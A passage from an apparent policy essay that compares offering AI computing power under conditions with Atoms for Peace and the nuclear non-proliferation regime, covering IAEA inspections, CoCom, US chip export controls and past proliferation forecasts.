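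AI's general usefulness also helps the supplier's case. Little more than 30 countries use nuclear power, and most others never wanted a reactor, but nearly every government could use computing power for hospitals, tax collection or translation. The offer could therefore appeal to more countries than Atoms for Peace did, and exclusion does more harm. That harm also makes exclusion harder to defend, because a country refused a reactor has other sources of electricity, whereas refusing it good AI might hold back its whole economy. A supplier that wants the advantage of a widely useful offer would have to keep ordinary uses available to almost everyone and attach strict conditions only to the largest purchases.

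The nuclear regime did not begin with a treaty either. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors under bilateral agreements, set the conditions itself and sent its own inspectors. It began handing inspections to the IAEA in the 1960s, starting with Japan in 1963. The IAEA had opened four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the NPT opened for signature 15 years after it. The first broad American controls on AI chips date only from October 2022 and, as Belfield notes, they too began largely as one government's policy before allies joined.

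That history shows that unilateral conditions can become shared ones, though they do not always. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994 without offering a treaty to the communist countries it targeted. The United States handed over nuclear inspections because it had come to want a system that the Soviet Union would also support, and it has shown no similar wish to share control of chips.

Confident predictions of failure also deserve some suspicion. Asterisk magazine cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, most of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. Within a decade Sweden had decided against it, and many other countries followed. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build the bomb would do so, and had underestimated the effect of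 alliances, outside pressure and changes of mind. AI could still prove harder to contain, because models, unlike bombs, can be downloaded.
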